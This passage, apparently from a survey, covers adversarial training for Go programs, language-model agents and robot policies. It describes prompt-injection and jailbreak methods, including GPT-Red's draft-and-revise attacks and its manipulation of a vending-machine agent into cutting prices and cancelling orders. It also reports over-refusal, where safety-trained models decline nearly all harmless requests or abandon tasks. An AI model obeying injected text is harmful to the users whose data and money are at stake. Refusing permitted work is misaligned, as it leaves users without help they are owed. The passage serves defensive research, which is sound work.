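| Constructed positions, December 2023 | 0 | "Gift" | 91 at 512 | 6 |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Cyclic 3, gift 0 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75 at 4,096, 56 at 65,536 | 9 |
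| Nine rounds of retraining | Low single digits | Attacker from the ninth round | 59 at 4,096, 42 at 65,536 | 26 |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Low single digits | Two attackers trained outside the rounds | 81 and 91 at 512, 4 and 5 at 4,096 | 5 and 9 |
| Transformer network | 2.5 at 512 | Cyclic | 78 at 65,536 | 467 |

Each defence nearly eliminated losses to the attackers used in its training, but each program still lost to new attackers. The transformer had not trained against any attacker, so its low loss rate against the original attacker did not come from learning to defend against it.

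### Training on constructed positions

Wu began this defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo in two ways. They trained an earlier cyclic attacker for another 1,098 GPU-days, and it worked again. They also trained an attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a different flaw. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the attacker rescues a group that had looked dead.

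In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May neither attacker was a threat. However, a new cyclic attacker beat the May version after only 293 GPU-days of further training. At high search, it did better against that version than its predecessor had against the December version. Training on constructed positions had fixed only the known forms of the cyclic flaw. It is unclear whether the gift flaw is gone, because the new attacker was trained from a cyclic one and was unlikely to find it.

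### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Constructed positions cover only attacks people have already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the hardened KataGo.

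KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker. Over the nine rounds, its training took 282 GPU-days, while the attackers' training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo also retained what it had learned, because games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data. This rules out endless cycling between strategies, as in matching pennies, as the reason the defence failed.

The attackers kept finding variants by changing the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick and defend against them the same way, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one separately.

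The two attackers trained outside the rounds had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, so they are closer to what an outsider could build. Both found cyclic attacks again. One was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo. Nine rounds of retraining had therefore not raised the compute needed for an attack at 256 visits, but they had raised it at 4,096 visits, where neither outside attacker won more than 5 per cent of games.

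The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the retrained program lost 66 per cent of its games to the version it started from, though it was still far stronger than any human.

### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. A ring of stones can span much of the board, so Wu had suggested that the network might judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days, and it won two of three games against professionals.

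The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker won a few games without adjustment, and 409 GPU-days of further training produced the attacker in the table. That attacker's training compute, 467 per cent of the transformer's, looks high mainly because the transformer had trained so briefly. A convolutional network trained for comparison was also highly vulnerable to this attacker, so the attack did not depend on the transformer's design.

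The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, giving White an 80 per cent chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2 per cent, which was correct.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may reduce the problem. *ResTNet*, the network with this design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), lowered the measured probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent on openings from the cyclic games that Wang and colleagues recorded. However, recorded games can't adapt to the new network, so this result is comparable to those in the "earlier attackers" column above, where every defence performs well.

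### Why self-play missed the flaw

In self-play, a program practises only the positions that its own style of play produces. Rings are rare in those games. When one appears, both sides misjudge it in the same way, so neither exploits the other's mistake.

A group in Go survives if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026), an interview adapted from a podcast, Wu says the network probably learns the rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, and the network has seen too few loops to learn the exception.

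The experiments make lack of skill an unlikely explanation for the vulnerability, because both the transformer and the convolutional comparison network became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger. Lack of search explains only part of it. More search helps greatly against the gift attack, where the damage comes within a few moves, but in a cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come so long before the capture that even a deep search misses it.

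Rarity explains how the flaw arose. It survived nine rounds, in which almost a fifth of the games were against a cyclic attacker, because the network generalises poorly. Wu points out that ring size, eyes, neighbouring groups and the empty points around them combine in an enormous number of ways. The network seems to need examples of most of these combinations, whereas a person grasps the idea from a few.

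A more varied set of opponents might still help. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as Policy-Space Response Oracles, which might find strategies like the cyclic attack without human help, but they did not test any. Their nine rounds produced closely related attackers, which provide little evidence of what a diverse population would achieve.

### KataGo in 2026

In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says the added examples have enabled KataGo to correctly judge the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. He still calls the underlying problem "unsolved", because KataGo can always miss some unusual combination.

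KataGo has changed a great deal since the 2024 tests. Its public training page lists a larger type of network from May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues left out because supporting it would have taken extra engineering. The page also lists an even larger one from April 2026, and a transformer version followed that summer. *Transformers are here* (2026), an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the transformer version analyzes games better and misreads complicated fights less often.

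Nobody seems to have published a newly trained attack on any of these networks, so their robustness is unknown. Their greater strength doesn't imply that they are more robust, since vulnerability rose with strength in the earlier experiments. The 2024 transformer is also a good reason not to expect the new architecture to solve the problem by itself.

### When to stop retraining

A policy's success against the current attacker is not enough reason to stop training. KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker in every round, usually within a few dozen GPU-days, but this never guaranteed that it would beat the next one.

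The next attacker's lack of progress is also a poor reason to stop training, because the victim may still be vulnerable. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did poorly once KataGo had 16 visits or more, so KataGo could have seemed robust. The ninth attacker later beat those versions even when they searched heavily. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on a poor strategy. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

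A better stopping rule is based on how much compute a successful attack needs. Before retraining starts, the developer decides how much compute a realistic attacker could use and how much search the deployed policy will use. Every few rounds, the developer trains several attackers up to that compute limit from different starting points, including some that have never seen the intermediate policies. Retraining can stop when all of them fail. Other people can check this result, although it does not prove that the policy is safe.

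If the compute needed to find an attack stays flat from round to round, more rounds of the same kind are unlikely to help. For KataGo at 256 visits, finding attacks used about 95 per cent of the compute, and it would have been better to use more varied attackers that each needed less compute. Developers can also make attacks harder after deployment. All these attackers trained against a frozen program that they could query without limit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

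## Training language-model agents against hostile text

The trainer of a language-model agent has to decide what the attacker may do before adversarial training can start, because someone who sends the agent an e-mail can write almost anything. In Go, by contrast, the rules limit the attacker to legal moves.

A language model that uses tools is a policy whose observations are text and whose actions are mostly tool calls. Its reward usually comes only at the end of the run, when a program or a second language model (the judge) checks what the agent did.

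Several systems in this section learn from these late rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the reward $R_j$ of each attempt with the rest:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The update makes everything the agent wrote in attempt $j$ more likely if $A_j$ is positive and less likely if $A_j$ is negative. If two of four attempts earn 1 and the other two earn −1, the values of $A_j$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If an attack defeats all four attempts or none of them, the rewards are equal, every $A_j$ is zero and the agent learns nothing.

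Prompt injection comes in two forms. In a direct injection, the user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a file. The usual remedy is to rank the sources, with the developer above the user and the user above tool output, and to reward the model for obeying the higher-ranking source when two conflict. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give anyone.

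### Rules in place of a distance budget

Text has no useful distance budget, so trainers limit where the attacker may write, in what form and with what knowledge. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) gives the most detailed rules for these limits. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models.

For indirect injections, the attacker may edit one tool result or a few files that have no special authority. For example, it could replace a single search result or alter a downloaded market report, but it can't edit the user's file of standing instructions or change how the search tool works. The trainer usually decides in advance where the injected text goes, and sometimes also limits its length or requires it to fit the tool's normal format.

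The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It doesn't have the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes sees the defender's whole run afterwards. Programs and language-model judges reject any attack that breaks the rules.

Another rule keeps the original task solvable. Suppose a user asks when Friday's meeting starts, and the attacker controls the e-mail that gives the time. If the attacker may delete the time, the agent fails however well it resists, and it learns nothing about hostile text from the failure. When GPT-Red replaces an image, such as a scanned document, the new image must therefore keep every fact and value that the user's request depends on.

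### A round of self-play

OpenAI already had many ordinary tasks for training its models to search the web, handle e-mail and calendars, call functions and write code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attacked tasks by pausing the agent at a tool call and letting the attacker edit a designated part of the tool's output before the agent read it. The attacked tasks cover much the same range as the ordinary ones, and their number grows as OpenAI adds ordinary tasks.

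Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Draw a task, consisting of a conversation and a set of files, and choose a defender to attack.
2. Choose where the attacker's text will go and what it must achieve, such as making the agent send out simulated private data or delete a directory. Give the attacker the information that the rules allow.
3. Let the attacker work. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version. Discard the trial runs.
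4. Check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. Insert the final text and resume the defender's run from that point.
6. Compute the rewards of both sides.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The trial runs in step 3 make the attacker much stronger. In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker succeeded more often by revising a draft than by making independent attempts with the same number of queries, and the gap grew as that number increased.

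In an indirect injection, the defender's reward depends on both ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the user's task, while the attacker's depends on reaching its goal within the rules. These rewards are not exact opposites, because an agent can ignore the attack and still fail the task. In a direct injection, a program checks whether the model broke the higher-ranking instruction, and the rewards are often opposites. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it.

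OpenAI trained GPT-Red from its GPT-5.5 model, using about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over 100 dollars to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

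### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacks often collapsed into one narrow style, because an attacker that reliably beats its only opponent with one style gains nothing by finding another. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some very robust to different kinds of attack, so that it had to find each one's particular weakness. To check this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. Attacks it found against one defender did not always work on the other eight, so it had learned to tailor them.

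Training against an opponent that is also learning has a similar effect. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one attacker against a frozen chat model and another against a model that was learning to defend itself. The first attacker used the same tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while the second used no single tactic in more than 30 per cent. Here a population of policies keeps the attacker from specialising, much as a population of attackers kept the policy from specialising in the earlier wind example.

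### The results for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red alongside its ordinary tasks. Every production model since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners.

To test whether the training carried over to harder attacks, OpenAI ranked a set of strong attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling, and the whole domain of agentic coding. The training clearly generalised, but GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50 per cent of attacks on the hardest held-out set, compared with 89 per cent on the easiest. Some of the remaining failures were errors in the automatic grading.

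GPT-Red also attacked successive models in an internal copy of the 2025 competition. Its success rate fell with each generation from GPT-5.3 onward and was below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6, which was tested without the external safeguards a deployed product would add. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the original competition, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

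The largest gain was on one hard class of direct injections, where GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new training. The test attacks came from an attacker trained by the same method, so they resembled those in GPT-5.6's training. The two models are also several versions apart and differ in other ways.

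The 4 per cent figure is an average over attempts, and a real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 4 per cent chance, an attacker making 20 attempts would succeed at least once 56 per cent of the time. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 within a run, but no attacker in the reported tests was trained against the finished GPT-5.6. KataGo's defences looked just as strong until researchers trained new attackers against them.

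### Co-training against fixed attacks

GPT-5.6's results don't show whether the attacker needed to learn alongside the model. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a GPT-5 model against frozen attackers and against one that learned alongside it. Robustness improved fastest and most with the learning attacker. Numerical results from similar comparisons are available for four public systems.

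*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of continuing to train the attacker. The attacker and defender both start from the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes a complete task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs. In the baseline, the attacker is frozen after its initial training but still writes new attacks throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of the continued training.

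Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam trains a chat model that has no tools. One model rewrites a prompt as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, and neither role has access to the other's private reasoning. The baseline trains the same model on a fixed set of attack prompts.

In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the agent works through tasks in seven domains, such as banking and shopping. The attacker can write at several places within one task and adapts each new text to the agent's visible actions so far. The agent and attacker both train against a mixture of current and past opponents, while the baseline agent trains against fixed templates.

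*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, which trains a web agent that holds made-up private data. An attacker adds text to each page and wins if the agent leaks any of the data. In each run, the agent faces a random earlier version of the attacker, while the attacker always faces the latest agent. The baseline uses frozen language models that refine their attacks by trial and error.

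The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. To keep the comparison fair, it shows AgentSafeEvo without the task-weighting method described below and CoER without its last training stage.

| System and test | Before training | Fixed attacks or frozen attacker | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSafeEvo, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 |
| AgentSafeEvo, MCP Security Bench | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
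| Self-RedTeam, WildJailbreak attack prompts | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| CoER, adaptive attacker | 41.3 | 31.0 | 25.8 |
| CoER, fixed templates | 13.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| ARLAS (Gemma3 12B), AgentDojo | 6.3 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Co-training has the lowest rate in every row, but the size of its advantage depends on the test. CoER's two rows come from the same trained models, yet the baseline and the co-trained agent are too close to separate under fixed templates and five points apart under an adaptive attacker. A developer who tested only on fixed attacks would conclude that co-training had not helped.

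The same may be true of ARLAS, since the AgentDojo test also uses ready-made attacks. On unseen web tasks, the ARLAS agent leaked significantly less than every rival, whichever learned attacker it faced. Training against past opponents also helped. When the ARLAS agent trained only against the latest attacker, its rate on AgentDojo was 6.6 per cent, slightly worse than before training. In CoER, leaving out past opponents raised the adaptive rate from 25.8 to 28.1 per cent.

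These results are fairly consistent for such different systems, although the models are small and some numbers come from a single training run. CoER, for example, was trained once and tested with three random seeds. Self-RedTeam's advantage also varies between tests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, its rate was 10.6 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for the baseline.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for co-training. Suppose the judge scores a plain refusal as zero and a harmful answer as negative. The defender can then guarantee at least zero by always refusing. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing. At an equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing, the defender must therefore answer every prompt safely. Training may not reach this equilibrium, though, as the game of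 matching pennies showed, and the guarantee rules out only answers that the judge scores as harmful. The full system's rewards also include terms that the argument leaves out.

### Reusing the trained attackers

Co-training also produces an attacker, which may be as useful as the defender. In CoER's last stage, the researchers used the stored attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept the runs in which these "teachers" resisted every attack and finished the task. After removing duplicates and adding some runs without attacks, they had 5,760 examples for the co-trained agent to imitate.

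This stage lowered the adaptive attack success rate from 25.8 to 0.2 per cent. It also raised safe completion, the share of tasks finished without obeying an attack, from 54.8 to 76.2 per cent. To find out what produced these gains, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting model and the attacks that the teachers faced. Each cell gives attack success and then safe completion, in per cent.

| Starting model | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced co-trained attackers |
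|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 / 59.0 | 6.0 / 67.0 |
| Co-trained | 9.0 / 65.0 | 0.3 / 75.4 |

Both parts help, but the original model, which had never faced a learning attacker, reached 6.0 per cent by imitating teachers that had. Even imitation under fixed attacks, at 15.0 per cent, did better than co-training alone. A model can therefore get much of the benefit of co-training from recorded data, provided that the attacks in the data come from a strong attacker. OpenAI relies on the same idea when it uses GPT-Red to generate attacks for GPT-5.6.

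The method needs teachers that are already robust. The same adaptive attacker had a success rate of 0.4 per cent against GLM-5.2 and 5.1 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company training the strongest model available has no better model to use as a teacher.

### Choosing tasks that still teach something

As GRPO's formula shows, an agent learns only from tasks on which its attempts turn out differently. AgentSafeEvo gives these tasks more weight. For several attacked versions of one task, it measures the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the agent's rewards on version $i$ and multiplies the updates of both models by

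$$w_i = 1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_k|\sigma_k-\bar\sigma|}$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average over the versions and $\lambda$ sets how far the weights may move from 1. The weighting lowered attack success on Agent-SafetyBench from 22.9 to 17.8 per cent. On ALFWorld, a test of planning without attacks, accuracy rose from 36.7 to 43.7 per cent.

AdvSim2Real, from Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, goes further and trains a third model to invent the tasks. Everything happens in a simulated web, where a frozen language model predicts the page that follows each click. Training has two stages of three rounds each:

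1. The task-writing model proposes web forms to fill in, and the agent attempts them. The task writer earns most for tasks that the agent completes about half the time.
2. The task writer stops learning, and an attacker starts. It may request one notice per run, which the simulator adds to a page. The agent trains on new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and ordinary tasks.

The attacker earns a reward only for turning a success into a failure. The algorithm first records runs in which the agent completes the task, then replays each one up to the chosen step with the notice added. PAIRED's antagonist attempts the altered environment itself, but a recorded run shows only that the task was solvable before the notice appeared. Hashmi and colleagues don't check that the task remains solvable, and the simulator sometimes removes a control that the agent needs.

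The table shows the percentage of 150 test tasks that the agent, a small Qwen3.5-4B model, completed according to a judge. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger model that took no part in training.

| Agent | No attack | Three attackers from training | Kimi-K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 |
| After stage 1 | 79.3 | 54.3 | – |
| After stage 2 | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 |
| Stage 2 only | 76.7 | 57.0 | – |

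Stage 1 contains no attacks, but it raised task completion under attack by more than six points, so part of the apparent robustness is ordinary skill at filling in forms. An agent that skipped stage 1 ended up almost as robust, so stage 2 alone was enough for most of the gain under attack. Stage 1 mainly improved performance without an attacker. The experiment doesn't include training against a fixed attacker, so it can't show whether co-training with a learning one works better.

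In a real browser, the agent submitted 44.4 per cent of forms correctly after stage 1, up from 25.6 per cent. The tests with attacks ran only in simulation, so the robustness results depend on a simulator that sometimes displays values the agent never entered and a judge that sometimes accepts wrong calculations.

### Attackers from outside the training run

Kimi-K3 did far more damage than the attackers that had trained with the agent. The fully trained agent still lost about 50 of its 81 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement against Kimi-K3 came in the first round of stage 2. Some of the lost tasks may have become impossible, but the same may be true of tasks lost to the other attackers.

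CoER's very low attack success rate also depends on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as an adaptive attacker. The attack success rate fell from 37.4 per cent before training to 15.8 after co-training and 14.1 after the imitation stage. The imitation stage had almost eliminated successful attacks in the main test, but here it reduced them only slightly, although it raised safe completion from 70.4 to 77.1 per cent. It worked much better against ready-made attacks from outside, cutting the success rate on one set from 17.1 to 2.5 per cent. The agent's remaining weakness therefore seems to be unfamiliar attackers that adapt.

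Two other tests of CoER come closer to the tests that defeated KataGo. In the first, four stored attackers each attempted every task twice, and the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 0.3 to 5.0 per cent. In the second, an attacker from the middle of co-training kept training against the frozen final agent and never succeeded in more than 0.6 per cent of the runs that counted. This is a good result, but that attacker shared a base model and a training history with the attackers CoER had already learned to resist. In Go, attackers trained outside the defence's own rounds were the more informative test.

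Self-RedTeam, which trained only on single messages, has a similar gap. X-Teaming, an attack system that plans over a whole conversation, succeeded on 76 per cent of targets against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66 per cent against the trained one. AgentSafeEvo's final attacker still succeeded in about half of its attempts against the final defender on new tasks, compared with 93 per cent against the original model.

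### Over-refusal and unfinished tasks

Adversarial training can lower the attack success rate by making a model do less, because an agent that does nothing can't obey an attacker. The model may refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, or abandon tasks as soon as anything looks suspicious. Both reduce clean return.

The loss of usefulness can be almost total. Liu and colleagues tested a rival defence, LLM-LAT, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model resisted nearly all harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests that it answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier chat-safety model on their agent tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.4 per cent of the time, but the model finished just 7.6 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked. It had a different base model, so safety training may not fully explain its poor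 performance, but the low attack success rate clearly has little to do with an ability to resist attacks.

The main protection against this is the reward. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and it wins if the defender refuses a harmless one. The three systems that train tool-using agents with co-trained attackers reward the agent as follows:

| What the agent does | ARLAS | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
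|---|---|---|---|
| Resists and finishes the task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Resists but doesn't finish | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Obeys the attack but finishes | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Obeys the attack and doesn't finish | −1 | −1 | −2 |

These numbers determine when an agent should stop. Suppose an agent that continues has a probability $p$ of obeying the attack and otherwise finishes the task. Under CoER, continuing has an average reward of $1-2p$ and stopping has a reward of −0.2, so the agent should stop only if $p$ is above 0.6. Under ARLAS, stopping is never better, because an unfinished task gets the same penalty as a leak. This prevents over-refusal, but an agent that can't finish its task also gets no extra penalty for leaking a password. AgentSafeEvo gives the same reward to an agent that obeys the attack and finishes the task as to one that safely gives up, which seems too lenient when the attack involves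 a password or a bank transfer.

With rewards like these, most of the agents lost little or no performance on unattacked tasks. CoER completed 80.5 per cent of them, up from 77.9 per cent before training. AgentSafeEvo's accuracy at calling functions stayed at 66 per cent, and its planning improved. Training under attack also gives an agent practice at the tasks, which can hide a loss of performance caused by the attacks, so a fairer comparison is with an agent that had the same practice without an attacker. ARLAS makes this comparison, and the two agents performed about equally well on unattacked web tasks.

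Filters can reduce task completion. AgentSafeEvo tested Prompt Guard 2, which removes suspicious tool results before the agent reads them. On AgentDojo, it lowered attack success from 22.2 to 16.4 per cent, but also lowered task completion under attack from 53.6 to 47.4 per cent. The co-trained agent had an attack success rate of 6.2 per cent and completed 66.5 per cent of tasks.

Some side effects appear only in tests of general ability. Self-play alone lowered a Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of everyday instruction-following, from 36.9 to 21.0. Mixing in examples of the model's own earlier answers raised the score to 38.1, but attack success on the WildJailbreak prompts rose from 27.2 to 37.2 per cent. Private reasoning also helped. A Llama model trained by self-play without it answered only 52.8 per cent of harmless prompts that had been made to look harmful, compared with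 93.6 per cent for the full method.

Choosing a model by attack success rate alone can lead to the wrong choice. One variant of AgentSafeEvo, which applied the task weights only to the attacker, had a lower attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench than the full method (14.1 per cent against 17.8), but its planning accuracy was also lower (29.1 per cent against 43.7). Wallace and colleagues say they tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal but give no figure, so it is unknown whether its robustness came with more over-refusal.

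## Training robots that act on images and written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. An attacker can target its cameras, its motors, the objects around it or the words it receives, including text placed in the scene as a prompt injection.

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder divides each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers (an embedding). A language encoder turns the words of the instruction into embeddings too. A large vision-language model, pretrained on images and text from the internet, combines the image and language embeddings to produce an action. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, outputs each action as a series of tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster version that adds a camera on the robot's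 wrist. π0 generates a short sequence of continuous movements from random noise.

These policies normally learn by imitation. Developers record successful demonstrations and train the policy to output the recorded action for each recorded observation, which requires no reward or simulator. Most tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four groups of ten tasks are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The best models complete more than 95 per cent of these tasks when nothing interferes.

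Imitation learning limits the available defences. A trainer can blur a recorded image and keep the recorded action as the right answer, but the recording can't show where a different action would have taken the robot. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RobustVLA* that errors therefore grow with the square of a task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the error. With reinforcement learning, errors grow only linearly because the policy practises correcting its mistakes.

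Guo and colleagues' method, from October 2025, uses imitation learning. In November, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced an unrelated method with the same name, *RobustVLA*, which adds reinforcement learning to a model already trained by imitation. It is the only defence here that uses reinforcement learning. The others train on recordings, except for the defences against printed patches, which retrain only the image encoder. Only the patch defences have been tested against attacks optimised to make the policy fail. The other tests use random noise or changes chosen in advance, which are weaker evidence of security.

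### The October RobustVLA

This method builds on π0's training, which mixes a recorded action sequence $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\varepsilon$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference $u=\varepsilon-A$ from this mixture and the observation $o$. To act, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

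The October method adds two worst-case terms to the ordinary loss:

$$\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)-u\rVert^2+\max_{\delta}\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}+\tau\delta,o)-(u-\delta)\rVert^2+\max_{\eta}\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau},\omega(o)+\eta)-u\rVert^2$$

The second term uses PGD to search for the small change $\delta$ to the recorded action that the network fits worst, and trains the network to output the changed action as well. No component of $\delta$ may exceed 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. The third term keeps the recorded action as the target but corrupts the input with a change $\omega$, such as a rotated image or a reworded instruction, plus worst-case pixel noise $\eta$ of up to 8/255.

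The algorithm picks one type of change $\omega$ at each training step. It chooses the type $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i+\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ measures how much this type has recently raised the loss, $n$ is the number of steps so far and $n_i$ is how often the algorithm has used this type. Suppose that after 100 steps one type has $r=1.0$ and 60 uses, and another has $r=0.8$ and 10 uses. Their values are 1.28 and 1.48, so the algorithm tries the second, about which it knows less. The published pseudocode updates these statistics with the negative of the loss, which would favour the least harmful type, so the sign needs checking before reuse.

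Guo and colleagues tested 17 kinds of interference on LIBERO, none of them optimised against the policy. The table ranks the ten that harmed plain π0 most and gives success rates in per cent. "Random changes" means training on randomly chosen input corruptions, a form of domain randomisation.

| Interference | Surface | Plain π0 | Random changes | October RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | Observation | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
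| Constant offset in every action | Action | 23.0 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian action noise | Action | 31.4 | 30.1 | 36.0 |
| Pushes on the robot | Environment | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Gaussian image noise | Observation | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Sudden action spikes | Action | 51.7 | 54.2 | 59.7 |
| Actions flipped to an extreme | Action | 52.7 | 48.5 | 58.7 |
| Colour changes | Observation | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
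| Uniform action noise | Action | 63.5 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Rotated image | Observation | 73.3 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Average of all 17 | | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Changes to the instruction lowered π0's success rate less, to between 79 and 85 per cent. The method's clean success rate was 95.5 per cent, compared with 96.0 per cent for plain π0.

The method nearly eliminates the harm from dead pixels and image noise, but success under the five action faults rises only from 44.5 to 53.3 per cent on average. This is expected from imitation, since the policy learns to output slightly wrong actions but is never trained to recover from them. Which type of interference does the most harm depends on the model and on the chosen strengths. For OpenVLA, it was Gaussian image noise, which reduced the success rate to 0.8 per cent.

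The gains were larger on a real robot arm, with policies trained on 25 demonstrations per task. Every policy completed every task when undisturbed. Under random disturbances such as motor miscalibration and misheard speech, the October method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. Part of that lead reflects the shortage of data. On one task, the October method succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time and π0 37.5 per cent with 25 demonstrations, compared with 95 and 65 per cent with 100.

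### The November RobustVLA

The November method lets the policy practise in the simulator with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. PPO compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts from the same starting point. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert_2^2,\ G_{\max})\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

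The middle term penalises the policy when a tiny change in the input would greatly change the probability of its action, with $G_{\max}$ as a cap. It resembles SA-PPO's steadiness penalty but involves no search for the worst false image. The last term penalises differences in the average action $\mu$ between the current policy and its previous version $\theta^-$.

Zhang and colleagues justify the last term with a bound on lost return that adds up all the changes made during training. The bound also has a separate term for action noise, which their penalty doesn't reduce, so the penalty may do more to stabilize training than to make the robot robust.

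During training, the algorithm adds random noise to observations and actions, and one version adapts the noise level to the policy's success rate. RIPT-VLA, the main comparison, uses reinforcement learning without the two penalties. The success rates below are percentages, all measured under random interference with no optimised attacker.

| Policy | Five image corruptions | Three levels of action noise | Rotated image plus action noise |
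|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| November RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| November RobustVLA, adaptive noise | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

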